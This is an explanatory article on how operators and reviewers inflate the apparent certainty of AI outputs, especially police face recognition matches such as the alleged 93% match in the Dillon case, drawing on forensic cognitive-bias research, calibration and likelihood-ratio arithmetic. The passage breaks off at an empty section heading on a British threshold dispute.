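# How people push AI systems into false certainty, and what forensic bias research offers against it

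## Confidence, bias and pressure: the terms and the measures

An AI system's result can look more certain than the evidence justifies, often because of the people who run the system or read its output. Forensic scientists have studied much the same problem for two decades in examiners who compare fingerprints, DNA profiles and faces. Most of the terms and measures from this research apply to AI systems with little change.

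A Florida case shows the problem. In December 2023 a sheriff's sergeant in Jacksonville ran pictures of an unknown man through a face recognition program and reported that Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features". The investigating officer put that figure in a warrant application, a judge signed the warrant, and a deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. This account comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed on Dillon's behalf, so these are allegations, not findings.

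### Who applies pressure, and where

An operator is any person or organisation that runs an AI system. Operators include the deployer, the organisation that sets the system's standing instructions and settings, and the user, who puts questions to it. In a police face search, the agency that decides how many faces the search should return is the deployer, and the analyst who submits a picture is the user. Similarly, a company that instructs its chatbot always to give a direct answer is a deployer, and the customer who types a question is a user. A reviewer checks the output and decides what to conclude from it. One person often has two of these roles. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and then decides whether to see a doctor is both user and reviewer.

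Operator pressure is anything an operator does, other than supplying relevant evidence, that pushes a model's stated certainty above what the evidence supports. It need not be deliberate, and not every rise in certainty is a sign of it. A model's stated confidence in a diagnosis may justifiably rise from 60% to 90% when a doctor adds a blood test result, but if the doctor adds no evidence and asks four more times for a firmer answer, any rise is due to pressure.

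Pressure can affect the system's input. The ACLU alleges that the Dillon search used an officer's mobile phone photographs of surveillance footage on a computer screen, and that the suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. In face recognition, the picture of the unknown person is called the probe image, and the ranked faces that the system returns are called the candidate list. The system still returns a candidate list for a poor probe image if the operator has set it to do so.

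Pressure can also change what the system states. A deployer may forbid a language model from answering "I don't know", or label a face recognition score "confidence". Either makes the output sound more certain, even though the system has no new information about the case.

It can also affect how a person reads and reports the output. According to the complaint, the sergeant's email left out how many candidates the search had returned, their scores, and any caution that the result was only a lead. Later accounts of the result differ considerably. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) calls Dillon a "possible match", the warrant calls him a "93% match on facial features", and Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), retelling a police report, describes him as the suspect with "93 percent confidence".

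### Calibration

Stated confidence is the certainty a system or person expresses, as a number or in words. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are right. A system or person that gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, is well calibrated if 90 are right and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 70 are.

A gap between confidence and accuracy can be measured only over many answers, because any single answer is either right or wrong. Seven right out of ten is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a judge who is right 90% of the time will still score that low or lower about 7% of the time. With 70 right out of 100, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

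Averages can hide overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 50%, and gets 35 right in each group. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, but it is 20 points overconfident in the first group and 20 points underconfident in the second. Researchers therefore often group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the sizes of the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. They call this average the expected calibration error, which is 20 points here.

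Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone who gives every statement a 50% chance of being true, in a set where half are true, is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help anyone tell the true statements from the false ones.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Whether a judge can tell true cases from false ones is a separate matter, and signal detection theory is the standard way to measure it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, explain it for faces. Each pair of images gives the viewer an impression of likeness, which is stronger on average when both images show the same person. The viewer answers "same person" if that impression exceeds an internal threshold. The answers therefore depend on how far apart the impressions from matching and non-matching pairs lie, and on where the viewer has set the threshold.

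Both can be worked out from two rates. *H* is the rate of yes answers to true cases, and *F* is the rate of yes answers to false cases. The function *z* converts a rate into a standard normal score, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.841) = 1 and z(0.159) = −1. Then:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a d′ of zero means guessing. The criterion is zero when the judge favors neither answer, positive when the judge requires a lot of evidence before saying yes, and negative when the judge requires only a little. These formulas assume that the impressions from true and false cases follow normal curves of equal width.

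Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 true pairs and 1,000 false ones. Later, a supervisor lets the reviewer know that the unit needs more identifications, and the reviewer checks a second batch of the same size and difficulty.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes answers to 1,000 true pairs | 841 | 933 |
| Yes answers to 1,000 false pairs | 159 | 309 |
| d′ | 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0 | 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0 |
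| c | −½[1.0 − 1.0] = 0 | −½[1.5 − 0.5] = −0.5 |
| Share of all answers that are right | 84% | 81% |
| Share of yes answers that are right | 84% | 75% |

The reviewer is as good as before at telling matches from non-matches, but now makes nearly twice as many false identifications. Overall accuracy barely changes, because the additional correct identifications offset most of the additional false ones. If 84% was the right level of confidence in a yes before, a reviewer who still reports 84% is now overconfident by nine percentage points.

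The choice of remedy depends on whether a machine's verdict changes d′ or the criterion. If the verdict distracts people from the images, d′ should fall, and getting them to look harder might help. If it instead lowers the amount of evidence they require, looking harder may do little. Howard and colleagues separated the two explanations by having volunteers rate pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, some with a label giving an earlier verdict and some without. In the answers they analysed, from 343 people, discrimination was the same with or without labels, but the labels moved the criterion, and with it the ratings, by a full step on the scale.

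### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a reviewer says yes. How much should that change anyone's mind? The likelihood ratio answers this. It is how many times more probable a finding is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

LR = P(finding | hypothesis true) / P(finding | hypothesis false)

A ratio of 1 means the finding doesn't support or weaken the hypothesis, and the further the ratio is above 1, the more the finding supports it. For a yes answer, the ratio is H/F, which falls from 5.3 to 3.0 after the supervisor's hint in the example above.

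A likelihood ratio is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. That also depends on the odds before the finding came in:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × LR

Starting odds can matter a great deal when a database is large. FACES, a face recognition database that many Florida police agencies share, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU complaint. Suppose that each image shows a different person, that the culprit is among them, and that nothing else distinguishes them. The odds against any one of them are then about 38.5 million to 1. A finding with a likelihood ratio of one million brings those odds down only to about 38 to 1 against, a probability of roughly 2.5%. Treating that ratio as near-certainty that the person is the culprit is the prosecutor's fallacy. DNA evidence can overcome long starting odds in a way that weaker kinds of evidence can't. As *The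 Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out, its likelihood ratios may reach around 10¹², enough to overwhelm starting odds of one in a million.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios from two findings is valid only if the findings are independent, given the hypothesis. A face search selects people for their resemblance to the culprit, so a witness who then picks the same person out of a line-up may be responding to the same resemblance. An innocent lookalike would also attract that choice, so the line-up choice adds much less evidence than it seems to. The ACLU makes this argument about the line-up in Dillon's case.

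Forensic examiners usually give likelihood ratios in words, such as "strong support", and these can be miscalibrated just as numbers can. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, reanalysed several tests in which trained examiners compared faces. For each image pair, they fitted a normal curve to the examiners' answers, then calculated a likelihood ratio by comparing how often answers at that point on the scale came from same-person pairs and how often from different-person pairs. In two European tests, whose answer scale tied each phrase to a numerical range, one pair had a calculated ratio of about 10, but the phrase that matched the examiners' typical answer stood for 100 to 10,000. Across the pairs with a ratio above 1, a median of 75% of examiners chose a phrase stronger than the calculated ratio.

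The computed ratios depend on the image pairs in the tests, some of which were chosen to be hard, and they pool many examiners. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic statistician, criticized an earlier study that used the same method, arguing that pooled data may not represent any individual examiner. Busey and colleagues replied that they were checking the scales, not the individuals, which seems fair. A gap of one or more orders of magnitude also leaves a good deal of room for error in the ratios.

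### A similarity score is not a probability

A face recognition program converts each face into a long list of numbers, often called a template or an embedding. It then compares two lists, typically by the cosine of the angle between them, as *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) describes. The resulting similarity score measures how close the two lists are, not the probability that the two images show the same person.

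Vendors report match scores on different scales. According to Digital Barriers' *What is the match score and what should my threshold be*, its scores can run from −1 to 1, normally fall between −0.1 and 0.85, and are not percentages. Innovatrics' *iFace SDK matching score threshold* defines the score as −10 × log₁₀ of the false accept rate, which is the share of different-person pairs that the system would wrongly accept at that score. A score of 30 therefore means about one false acceptance in 1,000 such pairs, and a score of 50 about one in 100,000. The officer's note in the Dillon case gave a figure of 93% and did not name the program. A score of 93 would mean about one false acceptance in two billion on the Innovatrics scale and could not occur on the Digital Barriers scale.

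A false accept rate is the probability of getting a score at least that high if the people are different. Treating it as the probability that the people are different, given the score, is the prosecutor's fallacy.

For this reason, Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026), in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, call a similarity score on its own "not forensically meaningful". As a remedy, they describe converting it into a likelihood ratio using two sets of reference scores, one from pairs known to show the same person and one from pairs known to show different people. If 2% of same-person pairs and 0.01% of different-person pairs produce a score close to the one in question, the likelihood ratio is 200. Forensic scientists also call this conversion calibration, and they grade it with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost. A lower cost is better, and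 a system that always returned a ratio of 1 would get a cost of 1.

The conversion is only as good as the reference pairs, so pairs of sharp passport photographs are a poor guide to a shadowed face on a photographed screen. A single similarity score also omits typicality, meaning how common the observed features are in the relevant population. Two faces might score as very similar because they share features that thousands of other people have. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) describes a full likelihood ratio as similarity divided by typicality.

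### Telling errors apart

Four kinds of error can produce the same wrong answer, and they call for different remedies.

Random error is scatter with no consistent direction. In one of the tests that Aggadi and colleagues reanalysed, 57 facial examiners compared the same two photographs of one person. Twenty-one leaned towards "same person", 14 towards "different people", and 22 towards neither. Some of that spread probably comes from lasting differences in how much evidence each examiner requires, and the rest from noise. Averaging several independent judgments reduces this scatter but doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share.

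Demographic bias is a difference in a system's errors between groups of people. Testing has repeatedly found higher false-match rates for people of colour, women, older people and young people, according to the ACLU, which represents a party here. Such bias can affect confidence. If different-person pairs in one age group tend to score higher, the same score is weaker evidence for that group, and a single conversion table for all ages will overstate the strength of that evidence.

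Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. The output may well be relevant, and ignoring it could also be a mistake. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes the problem as letting technology replace a judgment it was meant to inform, as when an examiner sees a high score and hardly looks at the faces.

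Contextual bias occurs when information irrelevant to the task influences a judgment. Such information should be given no weight. To detect either bias, Stewart and Kukucka assigned the suspect information at random. In one task, each candidate's face came with a score of 98, 90 or 84, and in another, with a biographical detail such as a conviction for similar crimes. Because any face could receive any score or detail, the faces could not explain a consistent preference for the one with the 98 or the conviction. Whether information is relevant depends on the task. A record of similar crimes may be a good reason for a detective to investigate someone, but it cannot help an examiner see whether two photographs show the same face.

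## How case information changes forensic experts' conclusions

To study contextual bias, researchers usually show forensic examiners the same evidence with different information about the case. They may say that the suspect has confessed or has an alibi. Neither fact affects how alike two fingerprints are, so neither should affect an examiner's conclusion about them. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London, co-wrote the best-known studies on fingerprints, DNA, toxicology and digital evidence.

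### Fingerprints

In 2004 Dror planned to show fingerprint examiners prints that they had called matches five years earlier, this time in a different context. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Dave Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain that the examiners would not change their minds and urged Dror not to waste time trying.

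In one study, five fingerprint experts unknowingly re-examined prints they had judged before. The researchers told them that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings, which implied that the right answer was "no match". Four of the five changed their earlier decision. Curley, Munro and colleagues point out in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that the study had no control group, so it can't show how many would have changed their answer without the story.

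In a second experiment, published by Dror and Charlton in 2006, six experts again saw prints from their own past cases. For some pairs, they were told that the suspect had confessed, which suggests a match, or had a verified alibi, which suggests no match. Stewart and Kukucka report that the experts changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing this. Dean's *Fingerprints, Experts and Emotions* reports that four of the six contradicted an earlier judgment.

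Some of those changes would probably have happened without the added information. Dror and Rosenthal (2008), in *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, measured how consistently six fingerprint experts judged prints from their own old cases. With no extra information, the experts reached the same conclusion 89% of the time. If the remaining 11% is also the rate of change for the pairs with a confession or an alibi, the added information accounts for only about six of the 17 percentage points. With so few experts, that difference may reflect only a handful of judgments.

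### DNA mixtures

A sample that mixes DNA from several people can be hard to interpret, despite DNA's reputation for objectivity. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) used material from a real gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had named other suspects in return for a lesser sentence. State law did not admit that testimony without corroboration, so the prosecution depended on the DNA. The analysts in the case concluded that they could not exclude one of the suspects as a contributor to the mixture.

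Dror and Hampikian gave the same charts to 17 analysts at a government laboratory, along with technical details such as the DNA concentration, but told them nothing about the plea deal. Only one agreed with the original conclusion. Four called the result inconclusive, and 12 excluded the suspect.

All 17 worked in the same laboratory under the same guidelines, so their disagreement is good evidence that reading a mixture involves personal judgment, but much weaker evidence of bias. Nobody randomly assigned analysts to hear about the plea deal, and the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways. If one in 17 analysts reaches a conclusion, the true rate among similar analysts could plausibly be as high as 29%, so the original analysts might have reached the same conclusion without knowing about the deal. Dror and Hampikian acknowledge that drawing scientific conclusions from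 real casework is hard. Stewart and Kukucka are less careful when they write that analysts formed different opinions if they knew about the plea bargain, which makes the study sound like a controlled experiment.

Experts have also disagreed widely in tests that included no case information. Dror and Hampikian describe an exercise in which John Butler, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sent the same DNA mixture data to many laboratories. The laboratories' estimates of how rare a matching profile would be ranged from one in 434,600 to about one in a quadrillion.

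### Drug tests

Forensic toxicology should leave less room for judgment. In one common screening test for opiates, the analyst compares a reading from a blood sample with a cut-off, and the sample needs a confirmatory test if the reading is below it. In *The effect of contextual information on decision-making in forensic toxicology*, Hamnett and Dror gave this task to 58 third-year university students. All of them saw the same five readings and a cut-off of 0.63, but some also read a short description of each death.

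One reading, 0.67, was just on the negative side. According to the case description, the dead person was a known intravenous drug user and lay near a syringe of brown liquid.

| Answer to the borderline case | No description | With description |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (no confirmation needed) | 70% | 59% |
| Unsure | 21% | 11% |
| Wrong | 9% | 30% |

With about 30 people in each group, chance could easily explain the fall in correct answers. The rise in wrong answers, from three people to eight, is harder to attribute to chance, though still borderline. Fewer students also said they were unsure, so the description seems to have made some of them more certain without making them more accurate.

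The students who read descriptions also made more mistakes on the four clear readings (15–19%, compared with 6–12.5% in the other group). This happened even when the description agreed with the reading, which bias towards the description can't explain. Hamnett and Dror suggest that the extra text may have made the task harder.

In a second experiment, 53 students from the same course chose which drug tests to order for five deaths. When the dead person was old, they often chose tests for medicines, and when the person was young, they more often chose tests for drugs of abuse. The task had no correct answer, and age may be a reasonable guide to what people take. But Hamnett and Dror point out that if a laboratory tests only one group for a drug, its staff will come to believe that only that group uses it.

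### Digital evidence

Nina Sunde, of the Norwegian Police University College, and Dror tested 53 working digital forensic examiners in a study published in 2021. Each had four to five hours to search the same 3 GB file for evidence of a leak of confidential information, according to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*. One group learned that the suspect had confessed. A second learned that the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute, which weakly suggested guilt. A third received information that suggested innocence, and a control group received only the basic scenario.

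Sunde and Dror then counted how many of 11 chosen traces, such as emails and chats, each examiner found. No one found all 11. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that the group given information suggesting innocence found the fewest and the group told about the wage dispute found the most. The confession group hardly differed from the control group, although a confession is much stronger evidence of guilt than a wage dispute. Perhaps a confession makes further searching seem unnecessary, while a vague suspicion encourages it, but the experiment did not test this.

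Examiners who expected innocence missed traces that were in the file, while those with a vague suspicion were more thorough. This bias differs from a false match, in which an examiner links traces that don't belong together. Examiners with the same information also disagreed considerably. Their highest agreement score was 0.51, on a scale where values below 0.667 count as inadequate.

### Why ambiguous evidence is more vulnerable

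Stewart and Kukucka list studies in which case information affected judgments of difficult fingerprints more than easy ones, distorted bitemarks more than clear ones, and inconclusive polygraph charts more than conclusive ones. Case information would produce this pattern if it led examiners to require less evidence for a positive conclusion, such as a match. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) gives the example of a fingerprint examiner who unconsciously requires less similarity to declare a match after seeing photographs of mutilated murder victims.

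Suppose a confession lowers an examiner's threshold for saying yes by half a standard unit. If a pair of prints gives an average impression of similarity exactly at the old threshold, the chance of a yes rises from 50% to 69%. If the average impression is three units below the old threshold, the chance rises only from 0.1% to 0.6%. The threshold moves by the same amount in both cases, but the shift rarely changes the answer when the comparison is easy.

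Case information may influence DNA analysts more when the evidence is ambiguous. A complete profile from one person leaves little to interpret, but with a small or degraded sample, an analyst may have to decide whether a slight bump on a chart is a genetic marker or noise. Curley and colleagues, citing William Thompson, note that the first test may also use up a small sample. Case information may therefore matter most when no one can repeat the test.

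### Why experience and good intentions do not protect

The examiners in Dror and Rosenthal's analysis all had more than five years' experience and had passed every proficiency test, and their supervisors considered them very competent.

There is some evidence from crime scenes too. Before crime scene investigators assessed a scene, Van den Eeden and colleagues told them that the death was either a suicide or violent. According to *Justice at Risk* (2025), this information affected how the investigators interpreted the scene when deciding which traces to secure. Hamnett and Dror cite the same researchers' 2019 comparison of crime scene investigators with students as evidence that both experts and novices are susceptible.

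Experience may even contribute to the problem. Experts learn to look first at the details that usually matter, which makes them faster but can lead them to overlook an unusual case. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *A Forensic Science-Based Model*, give the example of a psychologist who has assessed thousands of people for faked mental illness. Everyone this psychologist has seen who reported both seeing and feeling a hallucination was faking. The psychologist may then fail to consider that heavy drinking can cause such hallucinations.

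Case information can bias even honest examiners, because people are usually unaware that a bias has affected them. An examiner who doesn't notice that a confession has made two prints look more alike can't correct for it. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, a global survey of forensic examiners by Jeff Kukucka and colleagues, found that most thought they were immune to bias or could reduce it through willpower. Many recognized bias in other disciplines and other examiners but not in themselves, and fewer than half supported blind testing.

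Experts' loyalty to the side that hired them can also affect their judgments. DiCiro and Sreenivasan describe a study by Murrie and colleagues in which psychologists and psychiatrists rated offenders' risk from their case files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defense. An expert could show this bias while sincerely trying to be fair.

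### How strong the evidence is

*Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (Cooper and Meterko, 2020; first published in English in 2019), the main systematic review, identified 29 studies in 14 disciplines. Of these, 22 analyzed practitioners, trainees, or practitioners together with students, while most of the others used students or members of the public. Eleven studies concerned fingerprints, and no other discipline had more than three. Among the studies of practitioners and trainees, nine of the 11 that examined information about the suspect or the crime found that it influenced conclusions.

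Both reviewers worked for the Innocence Project (Innocence Project, 2019), which campaigns for people who have been wrongly convicted and so has an interest in the subject. They still criticized much of the research. According to Curley and colleagues' account of the review, many samples were small, some researchers used statistical tests that did not suit their data, and none explained how they had randomly assigned people to groups.

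Some results are also weak. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment with members of the public, the randomly assigned biographical details had only a marginal effect on how similar the faces seemed (p = 0.058), although participants most often misidentified the person with a record of similar crimes. The confession in Sunde and Dror's study had hardly any effect. Readers can learn little about the size of the bias from the number of studies that found it, and the small studies give only rough estimates.

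It is even harder to know how often bias changes conclusions in real cases. Researchers often choose difficult evidence because they expect an effect there, so the share of answers that changes in an experiment is not an estimate of the share that changes in ordinary casework. Curley and colleagues add that most experiments leave out the tools and procedures that examiners normally use, some of which might catch errors. But Dror and Hampikian argue that a made-up story has less effect than a real one because examiners don't fully believe it. If so, experiments could underestimate the problem.

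The research gives good reason to think that irrelevant information can change experts' conclusions, especially about ambiguous evidence, but the support for any particular figure for how often this happens is much weaker. *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* (2019) accordingly recommends that laboratories take bias seriously but weigh the risk against the cost of countermeasures, as they would any other business risk.

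### Does context make examiners more accurate?

In the Open University's *CSI*, Lee Curley and James Munro argue that it is premature to remove context from forensic analysis, because context may help examiners get the right answer. Police usually have some reason to suspect a person, so the prints from the scene are more likely than not to match the suspect's. A bias towards finding a match could therefore make examiners right more often.

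The arithmetic supports this. Take the reviewer from the previous section, whose criterion fell after a supervisor's hint while the ability to tell matches from non-matches stayed the same. Suppose now that the information is a confession and that 800 of 1,000 suspects really did leave the prints:

| | Without the confession | With the confession |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications, out of 800 | 673 | 746 |
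| False identifications, out of 200 | 32 | 62 |
| Share of all answers that are right | 84% | 88% |
| Likelihood ratio of an identification | 5.3 | 3.0 |

The examiner is right more often but falsely identifies almost twice as many innocent people, and each identification is weaker evidence than before. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to miss a guilty one. Thompson has modelled the process from the examiner's decision to the verdict. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, this work shows that when irrelevant information lowers the examiner's threshold for making an identification, it can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

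Curley and colleagues also cite evidence that context can reduce accuracy. In an experiment by Searston, Tangen and Eva, participants first judged fingerprints with feedback and learned a false association between the case information and the right answer. Their accuracy fell when the case information later seemed familiar.

A better defense of context is that some tasks require it. Information is task-relevant if it helps examiners answer their question from the evidence they must interpret. The DNA concentration was relevant for Dror and Hampikian's 17 analysts because it affects how to read the charts, but the plea deal mattered only to the prosecutor. Stewart and Kukucka quote guidance that makes the same distinction by urging examiners to "draw conclusions solely from the physical evidence".

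For other tasks, the physical evidence is not enough. A wound alone may not show whether a fatal shooting was suicide or homicide, and *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022) notes that officials often need other information to decide. In toxicology, the circumstances of a death can help someone choose which tests to run, but not judge whether a screening result of 0.67 is above 0.63. Hamnett and Dror therefore recommend withholding irrelevant case information from the people who read screening results, but not from those who choose the tests.

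This distinction also helps interpret an example that Curley and Munro use to show the danger of too little context. Detectives investigating a rape and murder told a laboratory to look only for semen, and its examiners missed blood that later proved essential to the case. The examiners needed to know which questions the investigation had to answer. But the example can also count against giving examiners context, because the detectives' instruction narrowed the search.

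Irrelevant information can lead an examiner to the right answer for the wrong reason. A confirmatory test might well have found opiates in the borderline blood sample, because screening tests sometimes miss drugs. That is a good reason to retest every sample with a reading close to the cut-off, under a rule the laboratory has written in advance, but not to retest only the samples from known drug users. Case information can also be wrong or incomplete, and a court might not admit it as evidence.

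An examiner who lets other evidence influence a conclusion can also cause a jury to count that evidence twice. Suppose that, on all the other evidence, the odds that a suspect is the culprit are 1 to 100. A confession has a likelihood ratio of 20, and a fingerprint comparison, taken alone, has a ratio of 5. If the two are independent, the odds become even, a probability of 50%. But if the examiner knows about the confession and lets it raise the reported ratio for the prints to 100, a jury that then adds the confession will reach odds of 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Curley and Munro acknowledge that jurors could overestimate the chance of guilt in this way.

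## How operators' choices shape what a matching system returns

The examiners in these experiments worked on evidence that someone else had collected, but the operator of a face recognition system helps produce the evidence by choosing the picture, the database and the settings. Each choice can help the system return a plausible face even when the culprit is not in the database.

### How a face search works

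Police run a one-to-many search when they have a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. The software compares the probe image's template with the template of every picture in the gallery, the database of known people. It returns the pictures with the highest similarity scores as the candidate list.

According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test that Britain's measurement institute ran for the Home Office, operators can usually change the maximum length of the candidate list and the threshold, which is the lowest score at which a face can appear on the list.

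A person then looks through the list for a possible match. In Britain a trained operator does this first and an investigating officer checks the result, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Police there are supposed to treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and to look for corroboration before acting on it.

### Choosing and editing the picture

Surveillance footage often shows the face in several frames, so the operator must pick one or search with several. Clare Garvie, a lawyer who studied police face recognition at Georgetown University, argued in a 2021 affidavit that defendants need to know about every frame police tried. If one frame leads to the defendant and another returns nobody, the second result casts doubt on the first.

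Trying several frames also raises the chance of a false candidate. Suppose the culprit is not in the gallery, and each search has a 5% chance of returning a candidate anyway. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten searches returns a candidate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Frames of the same face tend to produce the same errors, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 5%. An officer who sees only the search that returned a candidate can't tell that the others returned no one.

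Garvie also lists ways American police have edited probe images. They have pasted open eyes over closed ones, replaced an open mouth with another person's mouth and chin, mirrored half a face to make a whole one, and merged pictures of two people. The software makes a single template from the edited image, so pasted eyes count as much as real ones. People in the gallery who resemble the owner of those eyes will score higher than they should.

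Some edits, such as brightening a dark picture, are less risky because they add no new features to the face. When 3D software turns a face towards the camera, it fills in the hidden parts from an average face or from the visible side.

In 2017, New York detectives ran a search with a blurred, partly hidden picture of a man suspected of stealing beer, but it returned no useful candidates. One detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead and picked someone from the resulting list. Police eventually made an arrest. The scores in the second search measured how much each candidate looked like Harrelson. Two people can both resemble an actor without looking much like each other, so a high score was at best weak evidence that a candidate was the man in the original picture.

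Detectives can still compare their chosen candidate with the original picture, which should catch some errors. But when a picture is too poor to search, people often can't compare it reliably either.

A Georgetown report made the Harrelson search public in 2019. New York police did not dispute the report's facts and said they were reviewing their protocols, according to Security Sales & Integration's *NYPD Used Celebrity Lookalikes to Alter Facial Recognition Results, Researchers Say*.

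Some places have tightened their rules since then. Detroit allows facial recognition searches only for suspected violent crimes and home invasions, and forbids arrests based on a match alone. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the city's police made nine searches in 2025, one of which produced a lead. In November 2026 the British government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*.

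Poor probe images remain a problem, however. British police inspectors reported the same month that some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarizes coverage in The Guardian.

### Choosing the gallery and the software

A search can find the culprit only if the gallery contains their picture. The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million searchable pictures of people in custody, according to the Home Office. If police search it for someone they have never detained, every face on the candidate list will be someone else's. A larger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more lookalikes. Inspectors found that forces had kept custody pictures they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the gallery can still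 become candidates.

Operators also choose the software. Garvie notes that agencies running several algorithms on the same picture have received different candidates or different scores. As with multiple frames, an operator could report only the most convincing result.

Some operators keep using old software. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the Police National Database's face recognition program, made by Cognitec, the database was using version 5.5, although version 5.9 was current. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec said that its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

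### Setting the threshold

If the operator sets no threshold, a search always returns someone, because some face always has the highest score. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example in which eight candidates score between 3.142 and 0.016. With no threshold and a maximum list length of eight, the reviewer sees all the candidates, but a threshold of 3.0 leaves only the top one. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification".

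Police have a reason to leave the threshold off when a person will review the list. The culprit's face may score low if the probe image is blurred, and a threshold could then exclude it. But without a threshold, the list is just as long when the culprit is absent. A low threshold is a possible compromise, since it can still shorten the list. According to ID Tech, NIST now publishes figures on how much it does so for each algorithm.

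The National Physical Laboratory's test shows that an operator can introduce false matches and an age bias by lowering the threshold. The test used pictures of 401 people and a gallery of about 180,000 images. When the person was in the gallery, the right picture came top in all 3,513 searches. With a threshold anywhere from 3,052 to 3,981, the software also returned nobody when the person was absent. At 2,010, it returned a wrong face in 5% of the searches where the person was absent. That rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 or over.

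Setting the threshold too high causes a different problem. At 7,727, the software missed 5% of the people who were in the gallery.

The test pictures were in focus and showed the whole face, so they were much better than many surveillance stills. The laboratory warns that scores can change with image quality, so police may need to adjust the threshold.

The test gallery was also about a hundredth the size of the Police National Database. If comparisons are independent, a 5% error rate in a gallery of 180,000 means each comparison has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of a false match. A search of 19 million similar pictures at the same threshold would return about five false matches, unless the software adjusts for gallery size.

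### Why one in a million is not rare enough

NIST uses separate error measures for comparing two pictures and for searching a gallery. The false match rate applies to pairs of pictures, like the false accept rate described earlier. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold. This rate can be close to 100% even when the false match rate is tiny.

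Take a gallery of 10 million faces and a false match rate of one in a million. Each search makes 10 million comparisons, so on average it returns 10 wrong faces:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search returns no wrong faces is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

Suppose there is a 45% chance that the culprit is in the gallery and the search finds them. In 100 searches, the lists will contain about 1,000 wrong faces and 45 right ones. A candidate chosen at random is right about 4% of the time (45 out of 1,045). If reviewers always had to pick someone, even one who never confused two faces would be wrong in 55% of cases.

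A higher threshold removes wrong faces but also some culprits. The table shows what might happen in 100 searches, using assumed numbers of right faces to illustrate the trade-off.

| False match rate | Wrong faces | Right faces | Share of faces that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 47 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 45 | 4% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 40 | 29% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 30 | 75% |

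Human review helps, but most of the resulting identifications can still be wrong. Before the supervisor's hint, the reviewer in the first section's example said yes to 84% of true pairs and 16% of false ones. Given 45 right faces and 1,000 wrong ones, that reviewer would identify about 38 culprits and 159 other people, so only 19% of the identifications would be right. The real figure could be lower, because the wrong faces on a candidate list are the ones the software scored as most similar to the probe.

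When the pictures are good and the culprit is in the gallery, the culprit usually ranks first, so the top candidate is a much better choice than a random one. If the culprit is not in the gallery, the top candidate is only the closest lookalike.

The 45% figure may be too high. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches in 2023–24, or about 2%. More searches than that could have returned the right person, because reviewers may have overlooked or rejected some correct candidates. If only 2% of searches did, a randomly chosen candidate in the example would be right only about 0.2% of the time.

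### The British dispute over a threshold

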